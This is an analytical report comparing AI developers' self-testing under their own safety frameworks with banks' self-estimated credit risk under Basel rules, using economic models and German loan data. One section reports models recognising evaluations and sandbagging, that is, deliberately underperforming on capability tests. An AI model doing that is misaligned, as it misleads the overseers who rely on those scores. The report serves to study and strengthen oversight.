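# Incentives to under-detect danger when a company tests itself: bank capital rules and AI safety frameworks

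## How AI companies test their models against their own danger thresholds

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. They do most of this testing under rules they wrote themselves. A safety framework is a published policy in which a company sets danger thresholds for its AI models and states what it will do when a model crosses one. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as misuse filters, tighter security, a delayed release or a halt to development.

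When an AI company tests its own model and finds that the model has crossed a danger threshold, the company bears the consequences. Over time, it may come to find crossings less often than a neutral tester with the same resources would. This under-detection can be deliberate, or it can develop gradually without anyone intending it. Banks have faced a similar conflict since 2007, when international rules began to let them use their own estimates of credit risk to calculate how much capital their loans require. Researchers and supervisors have measured what the banks did, which makes their case useful for studying the problem.

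METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one, and nine of them set capability thresholds.

The most relevant frameworks here are those of three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been at version 3.3 since 26 May 2026, according to the company's version list (Anthropic, 2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compared the three companies in July 2026, used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, as Axios reported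 in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices in late September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on 17 November, still sorts its tests by the old danger levels.

### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most detailed public account of how a company gets from a threat to a safeguard. It starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI system could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI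 leaders, approves the threat models.

Each area then gets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" if it opens a route with no precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a human.

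Nobody can test directly whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon, so OpenAI uses indirect tests. Its staff choose or build automated tests and set in advance an "indicative threshold" for each, a score that suggests the model may have crossed the danger threshold. In the biology tests in use when OpenAI wrote the framework, the model was asked for sensitive information on five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. When the advisory group asks for them, OpenAI adds more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies or work by a third-party evaluator (an outside body that tests a company's models or reviews its risk assessment).

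Staff report the scores to the advisory group, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for more evidence. The group then recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. A High finding requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before release. After a Critical finding, the requirement also applies during development, and work must stop until the company has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

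OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair to one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which limits the group's independence.

Google DeepMind also begins with the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and defines each "Critical Capability Level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has published Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic itself determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, but since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request an external review of the reports. The Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

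Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most of the frameworks did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only the documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

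### Five routes to under-detection

Without lying, a company can make choices at every step that lower the chance of finding that its model has crossed a danger threshold. It can set the threshold high or leave it vague. It can run few tests, or tests that a dangerous model is unlikely to trigger. It can put little effort into drawing out the model's abilities, read the scores leniently, or test late or not at all.

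Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition attached. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is based on consequences, and a model crosses it by helping attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks is based on ability, for instance whether the model can automate an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

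A loosely worded threshold leaves more to decide after the test scores are in, when everyone involved knows the consequences of crossing it. But Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, makes a reasonable case for qualitative thresholds: these risks are not yet well understood, and a precise number chosen too early could be wrong.

The choice of tests is harder for outsiders to judge, because companies often use private ones. Even with good tests, the chance of catching a dangerous model depends heavily on how the company combines the results. Suppose it runs four independent tests, each of which catches a dangerous model 70% of the time. If one triggered test is enough to declare that the model has crossed the threshold, the company misses it only when all four tests do. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1%, so the company catches the model about 99% of the time. If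 all four tests must trigger, the chance of catching the same model with the same test scores is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%.

The stricter rule does have something going for it, since tests also raise false alarms. If each of the four wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, the trade-off looks like this:

| Tests that must trigger | Dangerous model caught | Harmless model flagged |
|---|---|---|
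| Any one | 99% | 34% |
| At least two | 92% | 5% |
| At least three | 65% | 0.4% |
| All four | 24% | 0.01% |

A company that wants to avoid false alarms can argue in good faith for requiring three of the four tests to trigger, but it will then miss about a third of dangerous models. The figures also assume that the tests fail independently. If all four share a weakness, such as the same poor prompts, they will tend to fail together, and in the extreme case every rule in the table catches 70% of dangerous models, so a long list of tests can give less protection than it seems to. OpenAI does not set a number of tests that must trigger for a model to count as crossing a danger threshold. It feeds the scores into what it calls a "holistic judgment", so the combining rule can differ from one model to the next.

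Elicitation is the effort a company puts into getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or extra training. It can change a score substantially. A model that solves a task one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one allows a single attempt and the other allows ten.

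OpenAI commits to demanding tests, using the strongest settings, the best supporting software available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do. In practice, a company's testing can be less thorough than it should be. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts and prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, which may well be right, but this is again the company's own assessment.

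How a company interprets its test results depends largely on where it places the burden of proof. It can ask whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold, or whether the evidence rules that out. When scores are middling, the answer to both may be no, and the company would then act as if the model had crossed the threshold only if it had asked the second question. OpenAI took this more cautious approach in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a model then in development crossing its Critical threshold. Ruling out a crossing gets harder as models improve. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that doing so for its threshold on automated AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

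Testing can become lenient without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI's advisory group may consider how sound a test's method was, which is sensible, but people tend to look harder at results they did not want. If a team rechecks every test whose result crossed a threshold, finds real flaws in a few, and never rechecks the others, the number of crossings falls even though each correction is honest.

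Anthropic's 2024 review also found that the company had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company said the delay had given it better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The three-day delay was trivial, but the longer interval involves a trade-off, since it allows more careful work but also gives a model more time to improve before it is tested again.

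Outside testers can have little time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one assessment of biological risk. The biosecurity group got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, received near-final versions on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio had time to report a weakness in the safeguards, and OpenAI had time to respond with a corrected version, but the schedule was too short for a long laboratory study.

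If OpenAI has found that a model is below the High threshold, smaller or modified versions of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think their abilities have grown significantly. This rule avoids a lot of unnecessary work, but if OpenAI fails to detect that the first model has crossed the threshold, the error can carry over to every model derived from it.

### When the model underperforms

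A test can also miss danger because some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A model may perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites this finding as a reason for some worry about the biology scores.

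A model that hides its abilities is a different problem from a company that under-detects them, and this report is about only the company's part. Comparing the company with a neutral tester separates the two. The company has not under-detected anything if the model would also have fooled a neutral tester with the same resources. But it has if it had good reason to suspect that the model was holding back and made no allowance for this, when a neutral tester would have. OpenAI's framework names two possible allowances: better elicitation, or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

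### The same conflict in a bank

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners have put in plus the profits it has kept. When borrowers fail to repay, the loss falls on capital first, so a bank with enough of it can take heavy losses and still pay its depositors. The Basel rules, the international standards for banks, require more capital for riskier assets. The bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets (RWA). The basic capital requirement is 8% of that total. In the standardised approach, the rulebook fixes the weights. A loan of €100 million to a company without a credit rating typically has a weight of 100%, so the bank needs €8 million of capital against it.

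The internal ratings-based approach (IRB) lets a bank use its own risk estimates once its supervisor has approved the model behind them. The main estimate is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a year, which a formula in the rules converts into a risk weight. If a loan has two and a half years to run and the bank would lose 45% on default, a PD of 1% gives a weight of about 92%, and a PD of 0.5% gives about 70%. On €100 million, the lower PD cuts the capital requirement from €7.4 million to €5.6 million, even if the borrower is as likely to default as before. Capital is an expensive way to fund a loan because shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders do. The bank can use the €1.8 million it has freed to support more lending or pay it out to its owners. A lower PD spares a bank a cost, just as a capability test that finds nothing dangerous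 spares an AI company one, and in both cases the firm produces the result itself.

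## What economic theory predicts when a firm tests itself

A firm that tests its own product gains from finding less danger whenever finding a danger would cost it more than the resulting harm would. A small model makes this condition exact, but it is only an illustration and its numbers are made up.

Suppose a firm's system is over a danger threshold with probability q, and the firm's tests detect a crossing with probability d. Detection costs the firm K, which covers the safeguards and the delay. An undetected crossing costs the firm h on average, for instance through lawsuits and lost customers, and it costs other people L. The firm's expected cost is

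q[dK + (1 − d)h]

The expected cost to society, including the firm, is

q[dK + (1 − d)(h + L)]

A lower d benefits the firm whenever K exceeds h but harms society whenever K is below h + L. Their interests therefore conflict whenever K lies between h and h + L, and this range widens as more of the harm falls on other people.

Take q = 0.2, K = 100, h = 30 and L = 400, and let the firm's detection rate fall from 90% to 40%:

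| Expected cost | d = 0.9 | d = 0.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the firm | 18.6 | 11.6 | −7 |
| To other people | 8 | 48 | +40 |
| Total | 26.6 | 59.6 | +33 |

The firm saves 7 and society loses 33.

The model assumes that detection leads to safeguards that prevent all of the harm, but real safeguards may prevent only part of it. With these numbers, detection still benefits society on net if the safeguards prevent more than 23% of the harm (100 out of 430). The model also ignores false alarms and the cost of testing, both of which can justify a detection rate below 100%.

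### Making the firm pay for the harm

One remedy is to raise h. If the firm had to compensate other people for just 17.5% of their losses, h would rise from 30 to 100, and the firm would no longer gain by missing a crossing.

Customers can also push h up. In the theory set out in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay its developer more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. But the paper's analysis of regulation assumes perfect enforcement and a workable audit backed by large fines. It is far from clear that an outsider could carry out such an audit of a company that tests itself.

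The effect of liability also depends on what the firm believes about the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its AI system will do. In the model, charging the developer for the actual harm does not give it the right incentives when it decides how much to test or whether to release. In the illustration above, suppose the firm had to pay for the whole loss of 430 but thought the harm only a fifth as likely as everyone else did. It would expect to pay 86, which is still less than the 100 that a detected crossing would cost it.

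The developer in this theory has its own reason to test, because the results help it decide whether a full release is worthwhile. The results are also public, so it can test too little but cannot misreport what it found. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator decide whether the developer must test before release, and on how many users, and then use the results to allow or forbid the release.

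### How weaker tests lower the detection rate

The model treats d as a number the firm can choose. In practice, it depends on how sensitive the tests are. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out the relationship for tests of AI models. They rank dangers on a single scale and take the highest level that any test finds as the estimate of how dangerous an AI model is. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of detecting a crossing is

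d = 1 − e^(−rg)

where r is the sensitivity of the tests and g is how far the AI model has gone beyond the threshold. Suppose that r and g together give a detection rate of 90%. Halving the sensitivity lowers the rate to 68%, and cutting it to a little over a fifth lowers the rate to 40%. Halving the sensitivity also means that an AI model has to go twice as far past the threshold before the tests are as likely to catch it as they were before.

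A neutral tester using this method would also underestimate the danger, so a low estimate does not by itself count as under-detection. Bova and colleagues name competition between AI companies as one cause of weak testing, because companies in a race may fail to develop good tests or to act on the results.

### Why closer supervision can lead a firm to learn less

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI companies with financial firms, which tend to game the stress tests supervisors use to see how the firms would cope with a crisis. It argues that AI companies might have considerable leeway to manipulate the information they share, so regulators need to work out when to inspect them and what to look for.

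Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, show that a supervisor who looks at everything can end up worse off, even if looking is free, because a firm that expects the supervisor to see all its information may gather less.

In their example, a bank owes its lenders $1. It has $1 in cash and some other assets, and it can spend the cash on a project that pays $2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success and the value of the other assets depend on which of four equally likely states the world is in:

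| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Value of the bank's other assets ($) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Project's expected profit ($) | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss that falls on lenders ($) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Expected gain to shareholders ($) | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.6 |

The supervisor wants the bank to invest only when the project is profitable overall, which is in state 4. The shareholders also want to invest in state 2. If the project fails in that state, the bank has only $0.30 to repay a debt of $1, and the lenders lose the other $0.70. The chance of failure is 60%, so the lenders' expected loss is $0.42. This is more than the $0.20 that the project loses on average, so the shareholders expect to gain.

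The bank can build a detailed risk model, which identifies the exact state, or a coarse one, which shows only whether the world is in state 1. If the bank builds neither, the supervisor forbids the project because it loses money on average across the four states.

Suppose the supervisor sees everything the bank produces. With the detailed risk model, the supervisor allows the project only in state 4, and the shareholders' expected gain is a quarter of 0.6, or $0.15. With the coarse model, the supervisor can rule out only state 1. The project makes a small profit on average across the other three states, so the supervisor allows it, and the shareholders' expected gain is a quarter of (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.6), or $0.185. The bank therefore builds the coarse model and invests in state 3, where both the shareholders and the supervisor would have preferred it not to.

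If the supervisor looks only at what the bank chooses to reveal, the bank builds both risk models, reveals the coarse one and privately uses the detailed one to avoid investing in state 3. It still invests in state 2, against the supervisor's wishes. Even so, the expected profit for shareholders and lenders together is $0.10, compared with $0.05 when the supervisor sees everything.

The result reverses if the bank owes only $0.80. The shareholders can then push less of the loss onto the lenders, so their gain in state 2 shrinks to $0.10 and their loss in state 3 grows to $0.20. They now earn $0.15 from the detailed risk model under full monitoring and $0.125 from the coarse one. The bank therefore builds the detailed model even though the supervisor will see it, and invests only in state 4, which is the best outcome for society.

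Leitner and Yilmaz also consider a supervisor who commits to looking at the bank's detailed risk model only some of the time. The bank gains from the model by avoiding investments that would hurt its own shareholders, but loses when the supervisor uses the same information to block investments that the shareholders want. It will build the model as long as the supervisor's chance of seeing it is no higher than the ratio of that gain to that loss. With a debt of $1, the ratio is 0.08 to 0.22, or 36%, and looking that often raises the total expected profit to about $0.12. With a debt of $0.80, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.1, or 200%, so the bank will build the model even if the supervisor always looks.

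Full monitoring is therefore best when the bank has either a strong reason of its own to want the information or very little reason to want it. In the second case, the supervisor could encourage the bank to learn more only by promising to look so rarely that it would hardly ever see the results. The supervisor does better to see everything the bank has, even if the bank then learns less.

The argument has two weaknesses as a guide to policy. A supervisor may find it hard to keep a promise not to look, and the theory assumes that the supervisor cannot tell the bank which risk model to build. A supervisor that could order the detailed model and see the results would get the best outcome in every version of the example.

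Leitner and Yilmaz suggest that the same reasoning applies to drug companies that study the side effects of their own products. If it also applies to AI, the effect of close supervision should vary with the type of danger. A company that sells coding tools wants to know how well its AI model finds software flaws, so it would probably test for that anyway. It has much less commercial reason to test whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen. For that kind of danger, giving supervisors access to the company's results may achieve little unless someone also requires the tests.

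Penalties can discourage learning too. Leitner and Yilmaz point out that if a bank pays a penalty only for investments it knew were bad, it has a reason not to find out which ones are bad. A penalty for every failed project does not have this effect, but it can deter the bank from some good projects.

### Penalties for surprising losses

A supervisor can avoid rewarding ignorance by basing the penalty on what the bank reported. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) studies such penalties and distinguishes two reasons why a bank's risk figures might be too low. The bank may have made an honest mistake, which the paper calls model risk, or it may know which risk model is right and report a more optimistic one, which the paper calls a "hidden model" problem.

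In Colliard's theory, the bank knows the true risk, and the supervisor sets its capital requirement according to the risk model the bank reports. A more optimistic report lets the bank lend more with the same capital. Misreporting also has drawbacks for the bank, such as the work of persuading the supervisor to approve the wrong risk model. Colliard's remedy is to make the bank pay when it suffers losses that were unlikely under the risk model it reported.

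For example, suppose a safe bank has a 2% chance of heavy losses and a risky bank has a 10% chance. The supervisor pays €1 million to every bank that reports low risk, but fines it €50 million if it then suffers heavy losses. The fine costs the safe bank €1 million on average, which the payment covers, so the bank loses nothing by telling the truth. If the risky bank claims to be safe, the fine costs it €5 million on average, so it loses €4 million after the payment. If lying is worth more than that to the risky bank, the supervisor can raise the fine and the payment together.

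The Basel rules have used a penalty like this for trading risk since 1996. A bank forecasts how much it could lose in a day, and its capital requirement rises if its losses exceed the forecast too often. Colliard cites research showing that banks' forecasts before the financial crisis were too cautious, and one of the studies suggests that the penalty may have been the reason.

Trading produces a result every day, so a bad forecast soon shows. A forecast of loan defaults usually covers a year, and a bank may have few defaults to compare it with. A penalty for bad forecasts fails completely when the error shows only in a disaster that bankrupts the bank. Suppose two risk models give the same predictions except about the chance that more than 15% of borrowers will default. A bank reports the more optimistic one, and the supervisor lets it hold so little capital that it fails when 10% default.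 In ordinary years, nobody can tell which model was right. By the time defaults pass 15%, the bank has no money left to pay a fine. Colliard's example is Dexia, which had good risk-weighted capital ratios before the losses that led to its nationalisation.

Colliard considers several solutions to this problem. The government could rescue failing banks that had reported high risk and let shareholders of other failing banks lose everything, which would reward honest warnings in a crisis. The supervisor could require enough capital for a bank to survive until the evidence appears, or it could reward banks for reporting high risk. If it cannot use penalties, it can make the capital requirement depend less on the bank's own estimate. This reduces the gain from an optimistic estimate, though Colliard argues that a simple floor on the requirement can backfire.

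A fine could also be too small to match the harm from a dangerous ability that a company missed in its AI model, because severe harm, as OpenAI's framework defines it, could cost more than the company can pay. In the economic model at the start of this section, h cannot exceed what the firm has to lose, however large L is. But an outsider can test a released AI model and show that it has a dangerous ability before anyone uses it to do harm, whereas nobody can test a bank's loans by making thousands of borrowers default. Penalties based on tests after release could therefore work where penalties imposed only after a disaster would not.

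### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A regulator can also require firms to publish what they find. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies how this requirement affects whether a firm investigates at all. In the paper's theory, a firm can pay to learn how harmful its product is, and buyers avoid products they think are risky.

If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because it may not have tested at all. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm must publish bad results too, so it gains less from testing.

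Suppose an investigation is equally likely to turn out well or badly. The firm earns 110 if it publishes a good result and 20 if it publishes a bad one. Under mandatory disclosure, it earns 60 if it does not investigate. Investigating earns it 65 on average, so it would pay at most 5 to investigate. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that publishes nothing earns a little less, say 55, because buyers suspect it may be hiding something. Investigating now earns the firm 110 half the time and 55 the other half, which averages 82.5, so it would pay up to 27.5. If the investigation costs 10, the firm will do it only if it can keep a bad result to itself.

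Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, because firms investigate more under a voluntary rule but buyers learn more of what firms know under a mandatory one. The difference disappears under strict liability, where the firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers then know the firm will compensate them, so they do not need the information.

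Less investigation is not always worse for society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure can lead people to spend more on gathering information than it is worth to society, and concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they know. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, showed that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome if the seller knows more than the buyer before investigating. AI companies are often in that position because their staff work with a model long before they formally test it.

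None of this makes a good case for letting AI companies keep dangerous findings to themselves. In Polinsky and Shavell's theory, voluntary disclosure helps because firms publish more good news, while the bad news stays hidden. A safety framework is meant mainly to reveal bad news. The theory better supports combining a duty to disclose with a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell write that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information.

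A required test can miss a lot. Polinsky and Shavell mention an American rule that required bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long the brake cables would last.

AI companies have a further reason to keep quiet. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that has proof of a dangerous ability in its AI system and chooses whether to warn the public. A warning helps others protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the company is ahead, and the rival may speed up. The most advanced companies have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced companies with proof of danger issue a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones.

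A larger reward for warning raises those shares to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could issue warnings. Adding a confidential way to report works better. With the original reward, 31% of advanced companies and 33% of the others report the danger, either publicly or in confidence. The chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%. These percentages are not forecasts, because Ding chose the numbers behind them for the example.

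Ding's theory starts after the company has found the danger, so it does not cover how hard the company looked. But a rival's response is part of the company's loss from a public finding, and therefore part of K. A company that could report a danger confidentially would have less to gain from a test that finds nothing.

### Telling strategy from honest error

A firm's risk figures can be too low on average even if it did not choose them for being low, because rare events are easy to underestimate from short records. A crisis with a 5% chance each year has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten years of data, and an honest analyst who relied on those data would miss it. Colliard mentions that in August 2007 Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row that, according to its own risk models, should each have happened once in 10^135 years. The models were clearly wrong, but that alone does not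 show whether anyone chose them to make the risk look small.

Colliard's solution is to check whether banks make larger errors when they would profit more from them, since honest mistakes should not depend on profit. He predicts that banks will choose more optimistic risk models when they have little capital, when demand for loans is high, or when the capital requirement responds strongly to their own estimates. They should also do so more often when their supervisors are weak. Together with the other theories, this suggests three predictions for both banks and AI companies.

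- **The bias should grow with the gain from it.** For an AI company, a crossing costs most when it would delay an important release or require safeguards that the company does not yet have. Once the safeguards are in place, another crossing of the same threshold costs little. Under-detection should then become less common at that threshold and more common at the next one up.
- **The bias should grow with discretion.** A company has more room to reach a convenient answer if its threshold is vague, if it chooses its own tests, or if it decides how to combine the scores after seeing them.
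- **The bias should grow with the difficulty of detection.** A low result is safer for the company if the tests are private and nobody repeats them, or if the error would show only in a rare disaster.

The prediction about gain is the most useful for ruling out honest error, because vague thresholds and hard-to-check tests can also make honest mistakes more common. Bova and colleagues' theory shows that weak tests produce estimates that are too low even when nobody wants them to be. The most convincing evidence would be that, among equally difficult tests, results were further below the truth when more money depended on them.

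Even that would not prove intent, because staff who have less time to test before an important release may miss more dangers without anyone having chosen a test for its result. That would be under-detection but not strategic misreporting. Researchers have looked for these patterns in bank loans, where they can compare a bank's estimate with what the borrower later did.

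## What loan records show about banks that rate their own risk

When Germany introduced the internal ratings-based approach (IRB) in 2007, banks had to move their lending to it one portfolio at a time, such as loans to small firms. Supervisors had to approve the risk models behind each portfolio before it moved, and the process could take five years. A portfolio waiting to move stayed under the standardised approach. The bank still estimated each borrower's probability of default (PD), because it needed those estimates to get its risk models approved, but they did not affect its capital requirement.

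A company could therefore have, in the same year, one loan whose PD affected capital and another, from a different bank, whose PD did not. Both banks were estimating the same chance of default, whatever the terms of their loans, because under a typical German loan contract a default on one loan counts as a default on all of the company's loans.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to test whether banks rated borrowers differently when the rating affected their capital. They studied the German central bank's records of loans of €1.5 million or more from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 adopted IRB. These were the largest banks, and they made about half of the loans.

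### Lower estimates when capital depended on them

For the same firm in the same year, PDs were 22 to 29% lower on IRB loans than on loans under the standardised approach. The 22% estimate also accounts for differences in banks' general optimism. For a borrower with the median PD of 0.38%, correcting the gap would raise the capital behind an unsecured €100 loan from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

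The lower PDs could have been the more accurate ones, but the default records show otherwise. These are the averages for all the loans made by the 45 banks:

| | IRB loans | Standardised loans |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

On IRB loans, the average PD was below the actual default rate in all five years, which included a recession and a recovery. The recession alone cannot explain this, because the same banks' PDs on standardised loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high after that. The IRB risk models were slightly better at telling weak borrowers from strong ones, but their PDs were too low overall.

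The interest rates suggest that the banks knew their IRB loans were riskier than they reported. For the same firm in the same year, they charged 1 to 2 percentage points more on IRB loans, although they reported those loans as safer. This is the most direct evidence about what the banks believed, but it is also the most limited. The central bank's records do not include interest rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayment patterns and company accounts. They could do this for only 1,677 of the 50,798 observations in the same-firm comparison.

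The extra interest makes up for the extra risk only if the bank keeps the money. During these years the IRB banks paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders, while the other banks, taken together, kept all of theirs and raised new capital.

### Whether the bias grew with the gain

Several of Behn and colleagues' tests bear on Colliard's prediction that the bias would be larger where a low estimate saved more.

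One test uses the shape of the Basel formula. The risk weight climbs steeply when the PD is very low and more slowly as it gets higher, so taking a tenth of a percentage point off the PD of a very safe borrower saves much more capital than taking it off the PD of a risky one. Behn and colleagues sorted the IRB loans into four groups of equal number by reported PD and worked out how much capital the banks would have needed if they had used actual default rates instead:

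| Reported PD | Actual default rate ÷ average PD | Capital per €100, as reported | Capital per €100, using actual defaults | Extra capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 | €24.4 billion |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 | €5.7 billion |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 | €3.4 billion |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 | €1.2 billion |

In the lowest group, the average PD was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. On Moody's rating scale, the first rate corresponds to a very safe bond and the second to one just below investment grade. Using actual default rates for all four groups would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This is a rough estimate based on five years that began with a severe recession, and a longer record might give a smaller figure.

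The table also exaggerates the pattern, because random errors in banks' estimates would produce some of it. The loans with the lowest PDs would include many whose PDs are too low by accident. The same-firm comparison is less affected because it sorts firms by the average of several banks' estimates. The pattern there is weaker but still clear. PDs were about 30% lower on IRB loans than on standardised loans for the safer half of firms, and about 12% lower for the riskier half.

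Banks that are short of capital gain more from reporting a low PD than banks with plenty. When several banks had IRB loans to the same firm in the same year, those with less capital reported lower PDs, by about 2% for each percentage point of difference in their capital ratios. Among the quarter of loans from the best-capitalised banks, PDs were not too low. This comparison uses only IRB loans, so the order in which banks moved their portfolios to IRB cannot explain the result.

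Banks that earned more of their income from lending also reported lower PDs for the same firm than banks that earned more from fees and trading. Larger banks reported higher PDs than smaller ones, which Behn and colleagues had not predicted. They suggest that large banks may have had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

Behn and colleagues also looked at whether more discretion led to more bias. Under the foundation version of IRB, a bank estimates the PD and the rules set the other numbers. Under the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe at the time. Loans under the advanced version had lower risk weights but higher losses and higher interest rates. The PDs fit this pattern less well, since in the last three of the five years they were further below actual defaults under the foundation version. Banks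 using the advanced version may have preferred to adjust the other estimates, which are harder to check. This comparison is the weakest of their tests, because it rests on simple averages and most of the differences were no longer statistically significant after controlling for the firm and the bank.

### The bias came in with new loans

Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks lowered the PDs of existing borrowers as soon as those PDs began to affect capital requirements, although this would have been the simplest way to save capital. For borrowers whose loans moved from the standardised approach to IRB, the PDs that banks gave at the next reassessment did not differ significantly from those before the move.

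The bias appeared in new lending instead. PDs understated actual defaults by more on IRB loans made in the year after the 2007 reform than on those made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010, which is large relative to the average PD of 1.8%. Standardised loans made in the years just before and after the reform showed no significant difference. The 2009 estimate for these loans is too imprecise to rule out a similar increase, but the contrast with IRB loans is clearer in 2010.

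A bank needed permission to change an approved risk model, but it had some control over the model's inputs. Some models used judgements about, for example, the quality of a firm's management or its competitive position. A loan officer who had doubts about a new borrower could leave them out of the rating and still charge more interest because of them. Behn and colleagues could not observe this directly, but it would explain why an approved model gave worse results after the rules changed.

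Supervisors had approved all of these models. Behn and colleagues suggest that they would have noticed a sudden fall in existing borrowers' PDs, but a new borrower has no earlier PD at that bank to compare with. Supervisors also had to check hundreds of models one at a time, and they did not see the interest rates. It can take years to identify a bad model from defaults alone. If 200 borrowers have a true default rate of 0.53%, there is a 35% chance that none of them defaults in a given year, and then even a PD of 0.06% would look too high.

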